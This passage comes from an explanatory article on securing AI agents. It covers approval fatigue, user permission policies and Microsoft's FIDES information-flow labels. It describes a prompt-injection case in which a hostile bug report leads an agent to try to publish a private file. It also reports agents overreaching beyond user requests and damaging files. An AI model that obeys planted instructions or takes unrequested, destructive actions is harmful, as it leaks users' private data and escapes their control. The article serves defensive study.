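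A policy check also can't replace every approval, because an agent may misunderstand a request and take a permitted action that the user didn't want. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim only that labels can replace approvals meant to stop attacks.

### Why approval gets weaker with use

Approval protects users only if they read the request and can judge it. When nearly every request is harmless, approving without reading rarely causes harm, so people learn to do it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research showing that repeated warnings receive less attention over time. It also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

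*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that products shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

Approval requests are often hard for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevented damage.

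Asking users for approval less often doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

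Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than participants who were asked about every action. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

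Since each member had four rules, the group must have had 35 members, who faced 245 unrequested actions and let about 60% through. By the same arithmetic, people who were asked to approve every action still let about 40% through. Yan simulated an agent that overreached on its own, with no attacker trying to make the requests look reasonable. The results are a warning about any design that sends difficult cases to the user, including Prudentia's endorsement step. Prudentia's evaluation assumed that people would reject every harmful request.

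Better prompts might help. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and who would receive it, using labels that an attacker can't change. They left designing and testing such prompts to future work.

### What has reached products

On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES is experimental there, developers have to turn it on, and at first it worked only in Python.

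Developers label the data each tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or tied to a user's identity. They also state whether each sensitive tool may run after the agent has read untrusted text, and the most confidential level of data it may send. The software then applies FIDES's checks and, by default, hides untrusted text from the main model.

In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. A hostile report leads it to open a private file and try to post the contents as a public comment. The software blocks the comment because the conversation now contains private data. The developer can instead have the software prompt a person, who can approve the comment.

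According to Microsoft's announcement, the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the dangerous default that Narisetty and colleagues criticised. But Microsoft's documentation, in a version from about a month later, gives the default as untrusted and public. The second default is safer against planted instructions, but it doesn't protect secrets. If a developer forgot to label a payroll database, a tool that accepts untrusted text and sends only public data could still send out the salaries.

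The documentation also describes a trial mode, in which the software tracks labels and records which calls it would have blocked, but lets every call through. An operator could use this mode to find missing labels and count false alarms before turning on enforcement.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two further steps the company took with its subsidiary GitHub. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server can attach labels to the data it returns if a developer requests them. It labels content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. GitHub's command-line coding agent has an experimental setting that enforces policies based on these labels, but only for some of the tools on that one server.

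Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to other existing servers, but for each tool someone must describe the structure of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests software could infer cautious labels from the descriptions some tools already provide, such as whether a tool only reads data. In its three accounts, Microsoft does not report how many developers have turned these features on or describe any attack on a real user that the features stopped.

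Other companies document simpler controls. According to Yan, Claude Code lets users allow, block or require approval for particular tools, commands, files and websites, and OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings with fixed policies and a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the operator has set the sandbox's limits correctly. Even then, the sandbox doesn't track whose text led to an action.

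OpenAI's August 2026 guidance for businesses comes closer to the principle behind FIDES. It advises companies to prevent untrusted text alone from authorizing consequential actions. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract is outside its task, so the guidance calls for separate approval. It leaves companies to build that check themselves.
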